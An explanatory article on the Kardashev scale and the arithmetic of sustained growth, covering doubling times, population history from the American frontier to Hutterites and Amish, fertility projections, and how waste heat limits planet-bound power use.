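# Exponential population growth, the Kardashev scale and the light-speed limit

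## The Kardashev types and the arithmetic of doubling

The Kardashev scale classifies civilisations by the power they use, from the level of a single planet to that of a whole galaxy. Nikolai Kardashev, a Soviet radio astronomer, proposed it in 1964. It has since become the usual yardstick for calculating when humanity's power use, growing by a fixed percentage each year, would equal the output of the Sun or of every star in the Milky Way. The calculation shows how long steady growth could continue before it met a physical limit. Published versions differ in their starting values, growth rates and targets.

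### What Kardashev was calculating

Kardashev's paper, "Transmission of information by extraterrestrial civilizations", is five pages long. Most of it works out how strong a signal would have to be for the radio astronomers of the day to pick it up, according to Space.com's explainer *The Kardashev scale*. A sender who does not know where the listeners are has to broadcast in every direction, so the signal thins out with the square of the distance, and sending much information over thousands of light years takes an enormous transmitter. (A light year is the distance light covers in a year.) All the power on Earth in 1964 would not have been enough to broadcast large amounts of information across the Galaxy. Kardashev therefore sorted civilisations by the power they might have available:

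- Type I has a technological level "close to the level presently attained on the earth" and uses about 4 × 10^12 watts.
- Type II can harness the energy that its own star radiates, about 4 × 10^26 watts. Kardashev's example was a Dyson sphere, a structure of collectors around a star that the physicist Freeman Dyson had suggested in 1960.
- Type III has energy on the scale of its own galaxy, about 4 × 10^37 watts.

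Nielsen (2014), in *What Kardashev Really Said*, went back to the original text and found that the types were search targets with clearly different roles. Types II and III would transmit, and type I civilisations such as Earth's would listen. According to David Darling's online encyclopedia, a type III civilisation could send a library of information across the observable universe in a three-second transmission, and Kardashev thought that searches should look for such signals because they were unlikely to detect a type I civilisation.

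Powers of 10^26 watts and more looked extravagant beside the 4 × 10^12 watts of 1964, but Kardashev argued that compound growth could produce them. If power use rises by 1% a year, it grows by a factor F in ln F / ln 1.01 years, where ln is the natural logarithm. Type II is 10^14 times type I, so reaching it takes 32.2 / 0.00995, or about 3,240 years. Type III is 10^25 times type I and takes about 5,790 years. Kardashev's published figures are 3,200 and 5,800 years. The 5,800 cannot be right, because the Milky Way is roughly 100,000 light years across and nobody could reach most of its stars in that time. Kardashev called his estimates "unquestionably of no more than a tentative nature" (quoted in Ćirković's 2016 review of the scale), and in later work he expected advanced civilisations to stay compact.

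The 1% was a deliberately low choice. Gurovich (2026), in *Kardashev's Conundrum*, points out that the same paper also cites a forecast from a 1948 book on energy of 3–4% a year for the following sixty years, and that almost all later writers repeat only the 1%. A news report of the period, Time's *Space Mystery from Way Out*, combined the two. It said Earth was growing at 3% to 4% a year and would become type II in a few thousand years, which is how long it would take at 1%. At 3–4%, growth by a factor of 10^14 takes between 820 and 1,090 years.

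### How type I changed its meaning

Kardashev defined a type I civilisation as one that uses as much power as humanity did in 1964. The term now usually means a civilisation that uses all the sunlight falling on its planet. For Earth, that is about 1.74 × 10^17 watts, more than 40,000 times Kardashev's figure. By his definition humanity was already type I in 1964, and it now uses about five times as much power.

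Nielsen traces the change in the definition of type I through several popular books. The historian George Basalla wrote that Earth falls short of type I because its inhabitants cannot capture all the sunlight that reaches them, and the physicist Michio Kaku based his definition on using all of it. Specialists make the same mistake. In *Projections of Earth's Technosphere*, Haqq-Misra, Vidal and Profitiliotis (2024) correctly describe the scale's original purpose as a constraint on transmitter power, but present type I as the stage that needs all the sunlight falling on the planet. *Energy, incessant obsolescence, and the first interstellar missions* (2011) handles the definition better. It reports that Kardashev considered Earth to have reached type I in 1964, openly rejects his value for type I, and substitutes an estimate of sunlight, 2.1 × 10^16 watts.

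There is a decent case for the new meaning, since a category based on one year's energy statistics goes out of date and a planetary milestone is useful. But the old projection does not apply to it. The 3,200 years are counted from 4 × 10^12 watts. Starting from a planetary type I of 10^16 watts, 1% annual growth would reach the Sun's output in only about 2,450 years.

The figure of 10^16 watts comes from the astronomer Carl Sagan. In *The Cosmic Connection* (1973), he proposed finer divisions, with a civilisation counting as type 1.0 if it used 10^16 watts for interstellar communication, type 1.1 if it used 10^17, and so on. This put humanity at about 0.7. Sagan said that a factor of about ten billion separates each type from the next. In Kardashev's figures the factors are 10^14 and 10^11, so Sagan had already moved type I upward. He gave no reason for choosing 10^16.

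Sagan's series implies a formula:

K = (log10 P − 6) / 10

Here P is power in watts, and log10 P is the exponent when P is written as a power of ten. K is 1 at 10^16 watts and rises by 1 each time the power increases by a factor of 10^10. Authors routinely credit the equation to Sagan, but he never published it. Ćirković, for instance, quotes the 1973 passage and follows it with "the equivalent formula suggested by Sagan". Robert Gray, a researcher on the search for extraterrestrial intelligence, looked for the equation's origin, and the earliest source he found was a Wikipedia article from November 2004.

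Gray's 2020 revision set out the formula explicitly. It counts all the power a civilisation produces, whereas Sagan counted only power for communication, and it extends the scale at both ends. Type 0 is one megawatt, which Gray described in Centauri Dreams' *How Far Can Civilization Go?* (2021) as the muscle power of a few blue whales or several thousand humans. Type 4 is 10^46 watts, roughly the power of all the stars in the observable universe. The Sun's output corresponds to K = 2.06 and the Milky Way's, about 10^37 watts, to K = 3.1. Real outputs matter more than round numbers when calculating limits, so type II below means the whole output of the Sun and type III that of the Milky Way. Type I keeps Sagan's 10^16 watts.

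Because K is a logarithm, percentage changes in it are a misleading measure of growth in energy use. The forecasting paper *2060* (2022) projects that humanity will reach K = 0.7474 in 2060, with K rising by an average of 0.077% a year. Over the forty years to 2060, energy use would grow by more than 50%, or about 1% a year.

### From growth rate to doubling time

A quantity that grows by the same fraction γ every year, compounded continuously, follows

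P(t) = P0 × e^(γt)

where P0 is the value at the start, t is the time in years and e is about 2.718. To find the doubling time T, set P(T) equal to 2 × P0. Then e^(γT) = 2, and taking logarithms gives

T = ln 2 / γ = 0.693 / γ

The doubling time is 693 years at 0.1% annual growth, 69 years at 1% and 35 years at 2%. In 1975, the astronomer Sebastian von Hoerner assumed, from the energy data then available, that power use grows 7% a year, which doubles it every ten years.

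Many papers compound once a year instead. Balbi and Lingam (2024), in *Waste Heat and Habitability*, write P0 × (1 + a)^t, where a is the annual increase. The two forms are equivalent if γ = ln(1 + a). Setting γ equal to a gives a slightly different result, but at low rates the difference is too small to matter. At 1%, the doubling time is 69.7 years with annual compounding and 69.3 years with continuous compounding.

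The formula can also give the average growth rate between two measurements. Balbi and Lingam put world energy use around 1800 at about 6,000 terawatt-hours a year, an average of 0.68 terawatts (a terawatt is 10^12 watts). Power use today is about 20 terawatts, or about 29 times as much. That is 4.9 doublings in roughly 225 years, or one every 46 years, for an average growth rate of 1.5% a year. Balbi and Lingam give about 2% a year for the industrial era, which fits the past sixty years better than the whole period.

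Population and power are separate quantities, and it is easy to slide from one to the other. If N is the number of people and p is the power each of them uses on average, then

P = N × p

Total power P is population N times power per person p, so ln P = ln N + ln p. The rate of change of a quantity's logarithm is its growth rate, so the growth rate of total power equals the growth rate of population plus the growth rate of power per person. A society can therefore double its power use without adding people, or double its population on a fixed supply if each person uses half as much. Power and population double in the same time only if power per person stays constant.

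### The baseline

The Energy Institute's *Statistical Review of World Energy 2026* (2026) puts the world's total energy supply in 2025 above 600 exajoules (an exajoule is 10^18 joules). Dividing 600 exajoules by the 3.16 × 10^7 seconds in a year gives 19 terawatts. The International Energy Agency's *Demand for all fuels and technologies grew in 2025* reports an increase of 8 exajoules, or 1.3%, which implies a total of about 620 exajoules, or just under 20 terawatts. Gurovich calculates 20.16 terawatts for 2024 from another compilation. The figures differ partly because of rounding and partly because of accounting conventions, such as how to count waste heat from nuclear plants. A reasonable round figure is 20 terawatts.

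For population, StatisticsTimes' *World population* (2026) takes 8.30 billion for 1 July 2026 from the United Nations projections. The U.S. Census Bureau's *World Population Day* (2026) has a slightly lower 8.2 billion for the same month. With 8.3 billion people, power per person is

20 × 10^12 watts / 8.3 × 10^9 people = 2,400 watts

That is about 24 times the roughly 100 watts a resting human body uses, and it covers everything, including industry, transport, heating, farming and power-station losses. On the decimal scale, log10 of 2 × 10^13 is 13.3, so K = 0.73.

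The growth rate of energy use is roughly the sum of the growth rates of population and power per person. Population is growing by 0.83% a year. Energy use grew by 1.3% in 2025 according to the International Energy Agency and by 1.7% according to the Energy Institute, so power per person rose by between 0.5% and 0.9%. Population growth accounted for more than half of the increase in energy use on the first estimate and about half on the second.

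### Counting the doublings

The number of doublings between two levels of power is the base-2 logarithm of their ratio, or log10 of the ratio divided by 0.301. Type I, for example, is 500 times present power use. Log10 of 500 is 2.70, so reaching Type I takes 2.70 / 0.301 = 9.0 doublings.

| Level | Power (watts) | K | Multiple of today's power | Doublings from today |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Today | 2 × 10^13 | 0.73 | 1 | 0 |
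| Type I | 10^16 | 1.0 | 500 | 9 |
| Type II (the Sun) | 4 × 10^26 | 2.06 | 2 × 10^13 | 44 |
| Type III (the Milky Way) | 10^37 | 3.1 | 5 × 10^23 | 79 |

Multiplying the number of doublings by the doubling time gives the total time in years. At 1% annual growth, each doubling takes about 69 years, so 9 doublings take about 620 years and 44 take about 3,050. Gray gave similar figures of 600 and 3,000 years in Centauri Dreams.

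The number of doublings depends little on the estimate of current power use. If current use were 19 terawatts, type II would be 0.07 of a doubling further away, which is five years at 1% growth. Even an error of a factor of two would change the total of 44 doublings by only one. The growth rate has a larger effect on the timing, since going from 1% to 2% cuts about 1,500 years off the time to type II. A change in power use per person also has a modest effect. If each person came to use ten times as much power as now, that would account for 3.3 of the 44 doublings and leave about 41 for population growth.

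People tend to misjudge how late the limit becomes noticeable. At 1% annual growth, 99.9% of the Sun's light is still unused 700 years, or ten doublings, before a society reaches type II, and half is still unused one doubling before. A society that watched only its remaining supply would see almost no shortage for most of its growth toward type II.

### Exponential, logistic and cubic growth

Nothing so far says that growth will in fact stay exponential. Two other curves matter once a population meets a limit.

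Exponential growth has a constant growth rate. Each year's addition is proportional to what is already there, and the curve has no ceiling.

Logistic growth starts out the same way but slows as the population N nears a carrying capacity C, the largest population that a place's energy and materials can support at a given use per person. The growth rate is γ × (1 − N/C). While N is a tiny fraction of C, the rate is close to γ and growth is nearly exponential. The rate falls to half of γ when N is half of C, and to zero when N reaches C. A population confined to one planet or star should follow a curve of this general kind, though it may not necessarily approach C so smoothly.

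If settlers spread outward at a constant speed v through evenly scattered stars, after t years they occupy a sphere of radius vt and volume (4/3)π(vt)^3, so the number of stars they can use grows with the cube of time. This cubic growth has no ceiling, but its annual rate is 3/t, which keeps falling. A sphere that has been expanding for 300 years grows by 1% a year, and one that has been expanding for 30,000 years grows by 0.01%. The volume doubles each time the total elapsed time increases by 26%, so each doubling takes longer than the one before.

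All three curves in the table below start from a population of 1 with the same growth rate, and time is measured in units of the initial doubling time. The logistic curve has a carrying capacity of 1,000.

| Initial doubling times elapsed | Exponential | Logistic | Cubic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 2 | 2.0 | 1.9 |
| 5 | 32 | 31 | 10 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 506 | 36 |
| 20 | 1.05 million | 999 | 178 |
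| 40 | 1.1 trillion | 1,000 | 1,074 |

After one doubling time the columns are nearly identical. After five, the logistic curve is still within a few per cent of the exponential, and nobody could tell from those measurements alone that a ceiling existed. By forty doubling times the cubic curve has overtaken the logistic one, and both are about a billion times smaller than the exponential.

Real energy data have the same ambiguity. Gurovich fitted curves to world power use from 1965, when it was 4.95 terawatts, to 2024. The best-fitting exponential grows by 2.01% a year, between the two rates in Kardashev's paper. A straight line that adds 0.244 terawatts a year fits just as well. Continued from 2024, the exponential reaches the Sun's output in about 1,500 years, while the straight line takes 1.6 × 10^15 years, more than 100,000 times the age of the universe. Gurovich's conclusion that type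 II is out of reach on any realistic path seems too strong. The fit does not favour the line, and the case against the exponential rests largely on waste heat making an Earth-like planet uninhabitable, which would not stop a population living elsewhere. Gurovich concedes that expansion beyond the home planet could restore exponential growth.

Kaplan (1971) argued in *Extraterrestrial Civilizations*, a translated Soviet volume to which Kardashev contributed a chapter, that an extrapolation holds for at most about as long as the record behind it. By that standard, sixty years of energy data support a forecast to the 2080s, and a 3,000-year projection can only describe what steady growth would require. Kaplan's examples of extrapolation gone wrong included an infinite human population around 2020–2030 and a similar runaway in power production around 2100, neither of which Kaplan expected to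 happen. Such dates come from curves steeper than an exponential, in which the growth rate itself rises as the population grows. An exponential never becomes infinite on a particular date. The growth rate of world population has since fallen, and the United Nations projects that it will drop from 0.83% in 2026 to 0.5% by 2046 and below zero by 2084.

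## Which growth rate a settlement population could keep up

Annual growth rates in human populations have ranged from below zero to nearly 4%. The highest rates occurred in small groups and newly settled countries, and lasted a century or two at most. Filling the solar system would take several times as long, so it matters what made each population grow and why its growth slowed.

### The American frontier

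Most writers start from a figure in Benjamin Franklin's 1751 essay, which is reprinted in full in Clarke and Franklin, *Two Americans on Trade and the Colonies' Value to Great Britain*. Franklin reckoned that an American marriage produced eight children, compared with four in Europe, that half of them grew up, and that people married at about 20. Each couple therefore left four adults, and the population doubled every 20 years. For his forecast, Franklin used a more cautious 25 years. He also wrote that North America then had a million English people, although barely 80,000 had immigrated. Growing from 80,000 to a million takes 3.6 doublings, or 91 years at 25 years each, so the population figures fit a 25-year doubling time if the typical immigrant arrived around 1660.

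The English economist Thomas Malthus repeated the 25-year doubling time for the United States in 1798, and Jones, in *Future Exponential Economic Growth in Space*, still uses it as the rate of an open frontier. It corresponds to γ = 0.693/25, or 2.8% a year. Franklin attributed this growth to cheap land, which let people marry young without fearing for their children's livelihood. The land was cheap because colonists were taking it from the people who already lived there. Europe had no such land. According to *The Demographic History of Colonial New England*, Europe's population rarely grew by more than 1% a year for long, while Canada and the white population of the English colonies grew by 2.5% a year through the eighteenth century.

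Some of the American growth came off ships. Macmillan's *A Growing Population and Expanding Economy in British North America* attributes about a quarter of the colonies' eighteenth-century growth to immigration and three-quarters to natural increase, the excess of births over deaths. The colonial population grew eightfold between 1700 and 1770, or about 3% a year, so natural increase alone was about 2.2%, a doubling every 31 years. For the United States after 1790, Haines, in *Components of population growth, by decade*, separates the two:

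| Decade | Total growth (% a year) | Natural increase | Net migration | Doubling time from natural increase alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1790–1800 | 3.0 | 2.6 | 0.4 | 26 years |
| 1820–1830 | 2.9 | 2.7 | 0.2 | 26 years |
| 1850–1860 | 3.0 | 2.1 | 1.0 | 34 years |
| 1900–1910 | 1.9 | 1.3 | 0.7 | 55 years |
| 1990–2000 | 1.1 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 109 years |

Malthus's figure therefore holds up for the early republic even without immigrants. But total growth was as fast in the 1850s as in the 1790s only because immigration made up for a fall of more than a fifth in natural increase. *The Population of the United States, 1790-1920* dates the start of the fertility decline to 1800 or earlier, so families began to shrink even though most of the continent was still open to settlers.

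A young settlement in space could likewise grow very fast, mostly through migration from Earth. Here γ includes only natural increase, because moving from Earth to a habitat doesn't change the total population.

### How many children a 25-year doubling takes

Let G be the average age of mothers when they give birth and T the doubling time, both in years. Over one generation the population multiplies by 2^(G/T). At modern mortality a population holds steady at about 2.1 births per woman: two to replace the parents, and a little more because slightly more boys than girls are born and some girls die before having children. The number of births per woman needed for steady growth is then

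B = 2.1 × 2^(G/T)

If mothers average 28 years old (G = 28) and the population doubles every 25 years (T = 25), each woman must have B = 2.1 × 2^1.12, or 4.6, births. The number falls to 4.2 if mothers average 25 years old and rises to 5.5 if they average 35. Women worldwide now have 2.3 births on average, according to the United Nations figures that IISD reports, so a 25-year doubling requires twice today's fertility. That is still far fewer births than the same doubling required in Franklin's time, when half the children died.

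Extra decades of life after the last birth change neither B nor G, so they would raise the size of the population once without changing its long-run growth rate. Longer fertile lives could raise the rate if women used the time to have more children, but growth would slow if they had the same number of children later.

### Hutterites and Amish

Two religious groups in North America have exceeded the frontier rate in modern times. The Hutterites, who live in communal farm colonies, are demographers' standard example of fertility without birth control. *Modelling the age pattern of fertility* reports that married Hutterite women born up to the early 1900s had about 10 children each. Colony preachers checked the family records, and researchers who followed up with interviews obtained complete maternity histories for 562 families.

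In the 1870s, 443 Hutterites chose communal life in what is now South Dakota. By 1990 there were 31,521. The population had doubled just over six times in about 115 years, or once every 19 years, with almost no converts. Growth then slowed. Anabaptist World's *Census documents growth of Hutterite population, colonies* gives 58,392 people in 2024, which implies growth of 1.8% a year since 1990, half the earlier rate. Births per woman had fallen from more than 10 in the mid-20th century to 4.8 by 1990, partly because people married later.

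Amish America's *The Amish Population Has Grown Over 130% Since 2000* puts the Amish population at 177,910 in 2000 and 410,955 in 2025, a doubling every 21 years. *Amish fertility in the United States* (Stone, Anderson and Thiehoff, 2025) reports just over six children per woman in both census survey data and the community's own directories. Nearly 90% of children join the church as adults, according to WYSO (2024). Six births at 90% retention leave 5.4 children in the group, and the formula above then gives a doubling time of 20.5 years, which matches the observed growth almost exactly.

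The latest estimate of Amish growth is lower. Amish America's *The Amish Now Live In Mexico* reports that the population in the United States and Canada grew by 10,245 in the year to 2026, to 421,200. At that rate, 2.5% a year, it would double in 28 years. One year's estimate is weak evidence of a slowdown, but it is a reason not to project the 20-year doubling time very far ahead.

### The world's peak and the projected decline

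World population has never grown as fast as the early United States did. *Global population growth peaked six decades ago* (Ortiz-Ospina, 2026) uses United Nations data to show that the world growth rate peaked in 1963 at a little over 2% a year. It fell below 1% by 2020. If the current rate of 0.83% lasted, the population would double in 84 years.

No official forecaster expects population growth to last. The latest United Nations revision, *World Population Prospects 2024* (United Nations, 2024), projects a rise from 8.2 billion people in 2024 to about 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s, then a slight fall to 10.2 billion by 2100. The rise to the peak is about a third of a doubling on a logarithmic scale. The report puts the chance of a peak this century at 80%, up from about 30% a decade earlier.

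Newer estimates are mostly lower. The economists Jesús Fernández-Villaverde and Patrick Norick estimated in August 2026 that world fertility had fallen to about 2.2 children per woman or less and might already be below replacement. The global replacement rate is somewhat above 2.1 because more children die in poor countries. The economists' model projects that the population will peak at 9 billion in 2056, according to the Chinese news outlet 红星新闻 in *新研究：2026年全球生育率或首次跌破更替水平，人口峰值将提前至2056年* (2026). IIASA's *What will society look like after the world's population hits its peak?* (2026) describes Samir KC's projections to 2300, in which the population falls to 4.2 billion in the central scenario. In the highest scenario it reaches a little over 15 billion, which is not quite double today's population after almost three centuries.

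### The doomsday equation of 1960

In 1960 Heinz von Foerster, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot of the University of Illinois published a paper in *Science* whose title gave the date when, by extrapolation, the human population would become infinite: Friday, 13 November 2026.

They had noticed that over many centuries the growth rate itself had risen with the number of people. Mullan and Hagq-Misra (2018), in *Population Growth, Energy Use, and the Implications for the Search for Extraterrestrial*, set out the mathematics. Ordinary exponential growth has dN/dt = γN with γ constant. If γ is instead proportional to N, so that γ = γ0 × N, then

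dN/dt = γ0 × N^2

Dividing both sides by N^2 and integrating shows that 1/N falls by the same amount, γ0, every year:

1/N(t) = 1/N0 − γ0 × t

Because 1/N falls in a straight line, it reaches zero 1/(γ0 × N0) years after the start, and N is then infinite. With γ0 = 5.0 × 10^−12 a year and N0 = 3.7 billion, the population in 1972, this happens after 54 years, in 2026.

Each doubling takes half the time that remains. In 1960, 66 years remained, so the next doubling would take 33 years, the one after that 16.5, and so on, with infinitely many doublings before the deadline.

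When it appeared, the equation matched past populations well, giving about 0.9 billion people for 1800 and 3.0 billion for 1960. It also had a plausible mechanism, since people who can communicate pool their inventions, and a larger population can then feed itself better and grow faster. But for about 2018 the equation gave 25 billion people, when there were about 7.5 billion. The predicted day has now passed, with 8.3 billion people alive.

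The growth rate stopped rising with population in the 1960s because people began having fewer children, which Mullan and Haqq-Misra link to better living conditions and education. Famine had little to do with it. Even without that change, the equation would soon have required a biologically impossible birth rate. Its growth rate in any year is one divided by the number of years left before the predicted population becomes infinite. That rate passed 5.6% around 2008, roughly what 10 births per woman, the old Hutterite level, would produce at modern mortality. By 2016 the equation required growth of 10% a year, or about 35 children per woman.

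### Reasons to expect slow growth

Falling fertility is the main objection to any high value of γ. Fertility has generally fallen as countries grew richer, and people who live in space will need a great deal of wealth and technical education. Poverty no longer guarantees large families either. Fernández-Villaverde and Norick found downward fertility trends in 219 countries and territories, with no clear sign of a lasting lower limit in any of them. William Newman and Carl Sagan argued that long-lived civilisations would hold their growth near zero.

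Space habitats may also resemble Franklin's cities more than his frontier. He observed that the cost of a family delayed marriage in cities, where deaths exceeded births. A new child on a Pennsylvania farm needed food and eventually some land, but in a habitat someone has to build the living space and the air and water systems first. Steven Nolt, who directs the centre that carried out the Hutterite census, suggested to Anabaptist World that colony housing might be one reason for the Hutterites' smaller families, because colonies follow a fairly standard blueprint, whereas an Amish family can add a room.

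It is also unclear whether people can reproduce normally away from Earth. Nobody has carried a pregnancy in space, and the longest anyone has lived in partial gravity is the three days that the Apollo 17 crew spent on the Moon. Soviet scientists put male and female rats together aboard the Cosmos 1129 satellite in 1979, but none of the females gave birth. Medaka fish mated and produced young on the Space Shuttle in 1994. More recently, the biologist Teruhiko Wakayama's group had astronauts grow mouse embryos for four days on the International Space Station, and some reached the blastocyst stage, just before an embryo implants in the womb. The same group obtained healthy pups on Earth from freeze-dried sperm that had spent almost six years on the station.

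These results make early development in weightlessness look possible, at least in mice. They don't cover implantation, birth or childhood, and the station orbits inside Earth's magnetic field, which blocks much of the radiation a more distant settlement would face. Rotating habitats could supply artificial gravity and thick walls could stop most radiation, so the problem seems more serious for the Moon and Mars than for purpose-built structures. Even a modest biological effect could slow growth noticeably. If a population that doubled every 25 years had a fifth fewer births, it would take 35 years to double.

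### Whether high-fertility groups take over

Average fertility may be a poor guide to the distant future. If some groups have many children and those children do the same, the groups become a growing share of the population and eventually determine its growth rate. Franklin made an early version of this argument, claiming that a sect that taught frugality and industry as religious duties would outgrow every other sect in Britain. Mullan and Haqq-Misra report a modern version, in which "renegade" subpopulations come to dominate the total population within a few generations.

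A few generations is too short for a small group. The Amish would need 14 doublings to match today's world population, which would take about 300 years at their average growth rate since 2000, or 400 years at last year's rate. That delay is still small compared with the thousands of years in a slow-growth projection, so the argument deserves to be taken seriously.

In *The heritability of fertility makes world population stabilization unlikely*, Collins and Page (2018) argue that fertility tends to rise because family size is partly inherited. Twin and family studies in low-fertility countries attribute roughly 20–40% of the variation in family size to genes. Because large families contribute more children to the next generation, the average child grows up in a family with one child more than the average woman has, under the random spread of family sizes that Collins and Page assume. With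 a heritability of 0.3, that gap raises fertility by 0.3 children per woman in each 30-year generation. When they apply this increase to countries where the long historical decline in fertility has finished, projected world fertility in 2100 rises from 1.82 to 2.21. If the same increase continued, fertility would take about 250 years to climb from 2.1 to the 4.6 needed for the population to double every 25 years.

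That last step relies heavily on a heritability estimate, which describes one population in one environment. Before birth control was common, fertility was almost entirely uninherited. *Cross-National Patterns of Intergenerational Continuities in Childbearing in Developed Countries* cites a correlation of 0.02 between the fertility of English mothers and daughters, from 10,931 pairs between the sixteenth and nineteenth centuries. For Amish couples who married between 1820 and 1879, the correlation between generations was below 0.1. Amish families seem to stay large because they belong to the group, so their continued high fertility depends on whether children stay and whether the group keeps its norms.

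Arenberg, Kuruc and colleagues (2022), in *Intergenerational Transmission Is Not Sufficient for Positive Long-Term Population Growth*, turn this into a simple test. Let F be the number of daughters per woman in the high-fertility group, adjusted so that 1 is replacement, and p the share of children who keep the group's fertility. Without converts, the group shrinks if

p × F < 1

A group whose fertility is 20% above replacement but which keeps only 80% of its children has p × F = 0.8 × 1.2 = 0.96, so it shrinks even though daughters resemble their mothers in fertility. For the Amish, six births per woman make F about 2.9, and 90% retention brings p × F to 2.6, well above the threshold of 1. At that retention, the group would keep growing until fertility fell to about 2.3 births per woman.

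High fertility is less dependable than high retention. The Hutterites kept 98% of their children into the 1970s, yet births per woman halved within a few decades. Among the Wenger Mennonites, another Plain group, births per married woman fell from 10.7 to 8.3 between 1966 and 1996. Arenberg and colleagues found fertility falling in 46 of 48 mostly developing countries and in all 16 of the population groups into which they divided India. Religious Americans still have more children than other Americans, but completed families shrank by about 20% in both groups between women born in the 1940s and those born in the 1970s. The Amish are the best exception so far. Stone and colleagues found little decline and no sign of birth control among the most traditional Amish households, though they found hints of it in less strict ones.

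The disagreement is about whether selection for large families would outpace cultural change that favours small ones. *The cultural evolution of fertility decline* describes a model by Kolk and colleagues in which low fertility cannot last unless new lifestyles that favour small families keep appearing. Once they stop appearing, people who want large families anyway come to make up most of the population. Such lifestyles have appeared steadily over the past two centuries, but nobody knows whether that could go on for another thousand years.

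Settlement in space could make it easier or harder for a high-fertility group to keep growing. An isolated colony would have high retention because its children would have few other societies to join, and its founders might be people who wanted large families. But the Amish limit schooling and avoid smartphones, which would be hard where survival depends on engineers. The subgroup argument makes a return to growth plausible, perhaps even likely over many centuries, but it does not establish a rate. The Hutterite population doubled seven times in 150 years, and reaching type II would take 44 doublings.

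### Three reference rates

The calculations below use doubling times of 25, 35 and 70 years. Doubling in 25 years is close to the natural increase of the early United States and is best treated as a fast case, since no large population has kept it up for long. Doubling in 35 years matches the world's peak growth rate in the 1960s. Doubling in 70 years means growth of about 1% a year, a little above today's rate, and even that requires more children per woman than the current world average. All three doubling times are for population, and power use could grow faster if machines multiplied faster than people. The birth figures in the table assume modern mortality, an average maternal age of 28 and no one leaving the group. At 90% retention, the fastest case would require 5.1 children per woman.

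| Doubling time | Growth rate γ | Births per woman | Growth over 1,000 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 years | 2.8% a year | 4.6 | 1.1 trillion times |
| 35 years | 2.0% a year | 3.7 | 400 million times |
| 70 years | 1.0% a year | 2.8 | 20,000 times |

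## Why growth has to leave Earth, and what cheap launch changes

Even the slowest of these three rates would eventually overheat Earth's surface if all the growth happened here. Every use of energy produces heat, whatever the fuel, so ending carbon emissions would not remove this limit. Cheap launch offers a way past it, mainly because people can use it to start populations elsewhere that then grow on their own.

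### How waste heat warms a planet

Apart from small amounts that people store or beam away, all the power a society uses soon becomes heat. A car's motion heats its brakes, its tyres and the air, and a lamp's light heats the walls that absorb it. A planet can lose that heat only by radiating it into space. Radiation rises with the fourth power of absolute temperature, which is measured in kelvins (K) from absolute zero, so a planet has to get warmer to lose more heat.

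Mullan and Haqq-Misra write Earth's energy balance as

4πR² × εσT^4 = (1 − a) × S + P

The left side is the heat Earth radiates. R is Earth's radius, T its mean surface temperature, σ the Stefan–Boltzmann constant and ε a factor that accounts for the greenhouse effect. On the right, S is the sunlight reaching Earth, 1.73 × 10^17 watts, and a is the fraction reflected to space, about 0.31. P is the power people get from sources other than sunlight, such as fossil fuels and nuclear reactors.

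Without P, Earth absorbs A = 0.69 × 1.73 × 10^17, or 1.19 × 10^17 watts. Dividing the balance with P by the balance without it cancels R, ε and σ, and leaves

P = A × [(1 + ΔT/T)^4 − 1]

where ΔT is the warming. With T at 288 K (15 °C), and clouds, ice and greenhouse gases held fixed, the results are:

| Non-solar power (watts) | Warming | For comparison |
|---|---|---|
| 2 × 10^13 | 0.01 K | World power use today |
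| 10^15 | 0.6 K | 50 times today |
| 10^16 | 5.9 K | Type I |
| 2.1 × 10^16 | 12 K | Dangerous heat stress over most of the planet |
| 8.6 × 10^16 | 42 K | Earth starts losing its water |
| 2.2 × 10^17 | 85 K | Water boils at sea level |

Direct heating from power use is trivial now and stays small until shortly before it becomes dangerous. Mullan and Haqq-Misra estimate that it starts to matter for the climate near 10^16 watts. They take 12 K as the most warming people could physically endure, and calculate that it would come at 2.2 × 10^16 watts, slightly above the figure in the table. At 2% annual growth, power use would reach that level around 2370. Type I is therefore about one doubling below the limit for human life on Earth's surface.

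The limit may be even lower. *Waste Heat and Habitability* cites ecological modelling in which rapid warming of about 6 K is enough to make global biodiversity collapse. In the table, warming reaches 6 K almost exactly at type I. By that threshold, a planet like Earth whose power use grows by 1% a year becomes dangerously hot within about 1,000 years of the start of industrial growth.

The same paper's ceiling for planet-bound civilisations, K = 0.85–0.9, looks like a mistake. Balbi and Lingam start with a planet at the cold edge of its star's habitable zone and add heat until it receives as much as a planet at the hot edge. For a star like the Sun, the conservative edges lie at about 0.34 and 1.01 times the sunlight Earth gets. The difference is 0.67 × 1,360, or about 910 watts per square metre. Over Earth's whole surface, 5.1 × 10^14 square metres, that is 4.6 × 10^17 watts, or K = 1.17.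 Leaving out the factor of 1,360 gives the published range. Their 6-kelvin threshold, applied to Earth, gives K = 1.0.

*AI Hastens Limits to Exponential Growth* (Nachtrieb and Smith, 2026) defines a "Kelvin limit" at which waste heat brings Earth's surface to the boiling point of water. Smith works at Blue Origin, a rocket company. The paper's formula puts the limit at about 22,000 times present power use, or 4.4 × 10^17 watts. This is twice the figure in the table because the result implies a starting temperature of about 254 K, roughly what Earth's would be with no greenhouse effect. Correcting the starting temperature brings the limit forward by one doubling. The assumed growth rate of 15% a year is a much larger uncertainty. At that rate, power use would reach the limit in 67 years. AI's electricity demand has recently grown that fast, but AI used only 1.5% of the world's electricity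 in 2024.

### Ways to raise the limit without leaving

Solar power adds less heat because most of the sunlight a panel collects would have warmed the ground anyway. The extra heat comes from light that the ground would have reflected, so a perfectly black panel adds about 0.31 watts of heat for each watt it collects. Mullan and Haqq-Misra find that such panels would cause 12 K of warming when they collected 6.9 × 10^16 watts, which would require covering 40% of the planet. Panels as reflective as the ground they replace would add no heat, but they could supply at most 1.2 × 10^17 watts, and that would require covering the whole planet.

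Engineers could also block some of the sunlight. Balbi and Lingam mention reflective particles in the atmosphere, shades in space and even moving the planet to a wider orbit. A complete shade would leave Earth with no natural daylight, but it would let waste heat replace all the sunlight the planet now absorbs, which again allows 1.2 × 10^17 watts. That is 3.6 doublings beyond type I, or about 250 years at 1% growth. Another 32 doublings would remain before type II.

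Food might limit the population before heat does. At 2,400 watts each, 10^16 watts would supply 4.2 trillion people, but Jones calculates that farmers could feed only 143 billion if they used all the sunlight reaching Earth as efficiently as they use it now. About 0.01% of the sunlight falling on food crops ends up as food that people eat, partly because so much of the crop goes to animals. Mullan and Haqq-Misra estimate that today's farmland could feed 17 billion vegetarians at 2012 yields if nobody wasted food, and that all the land on Earth could feed 180 billion.

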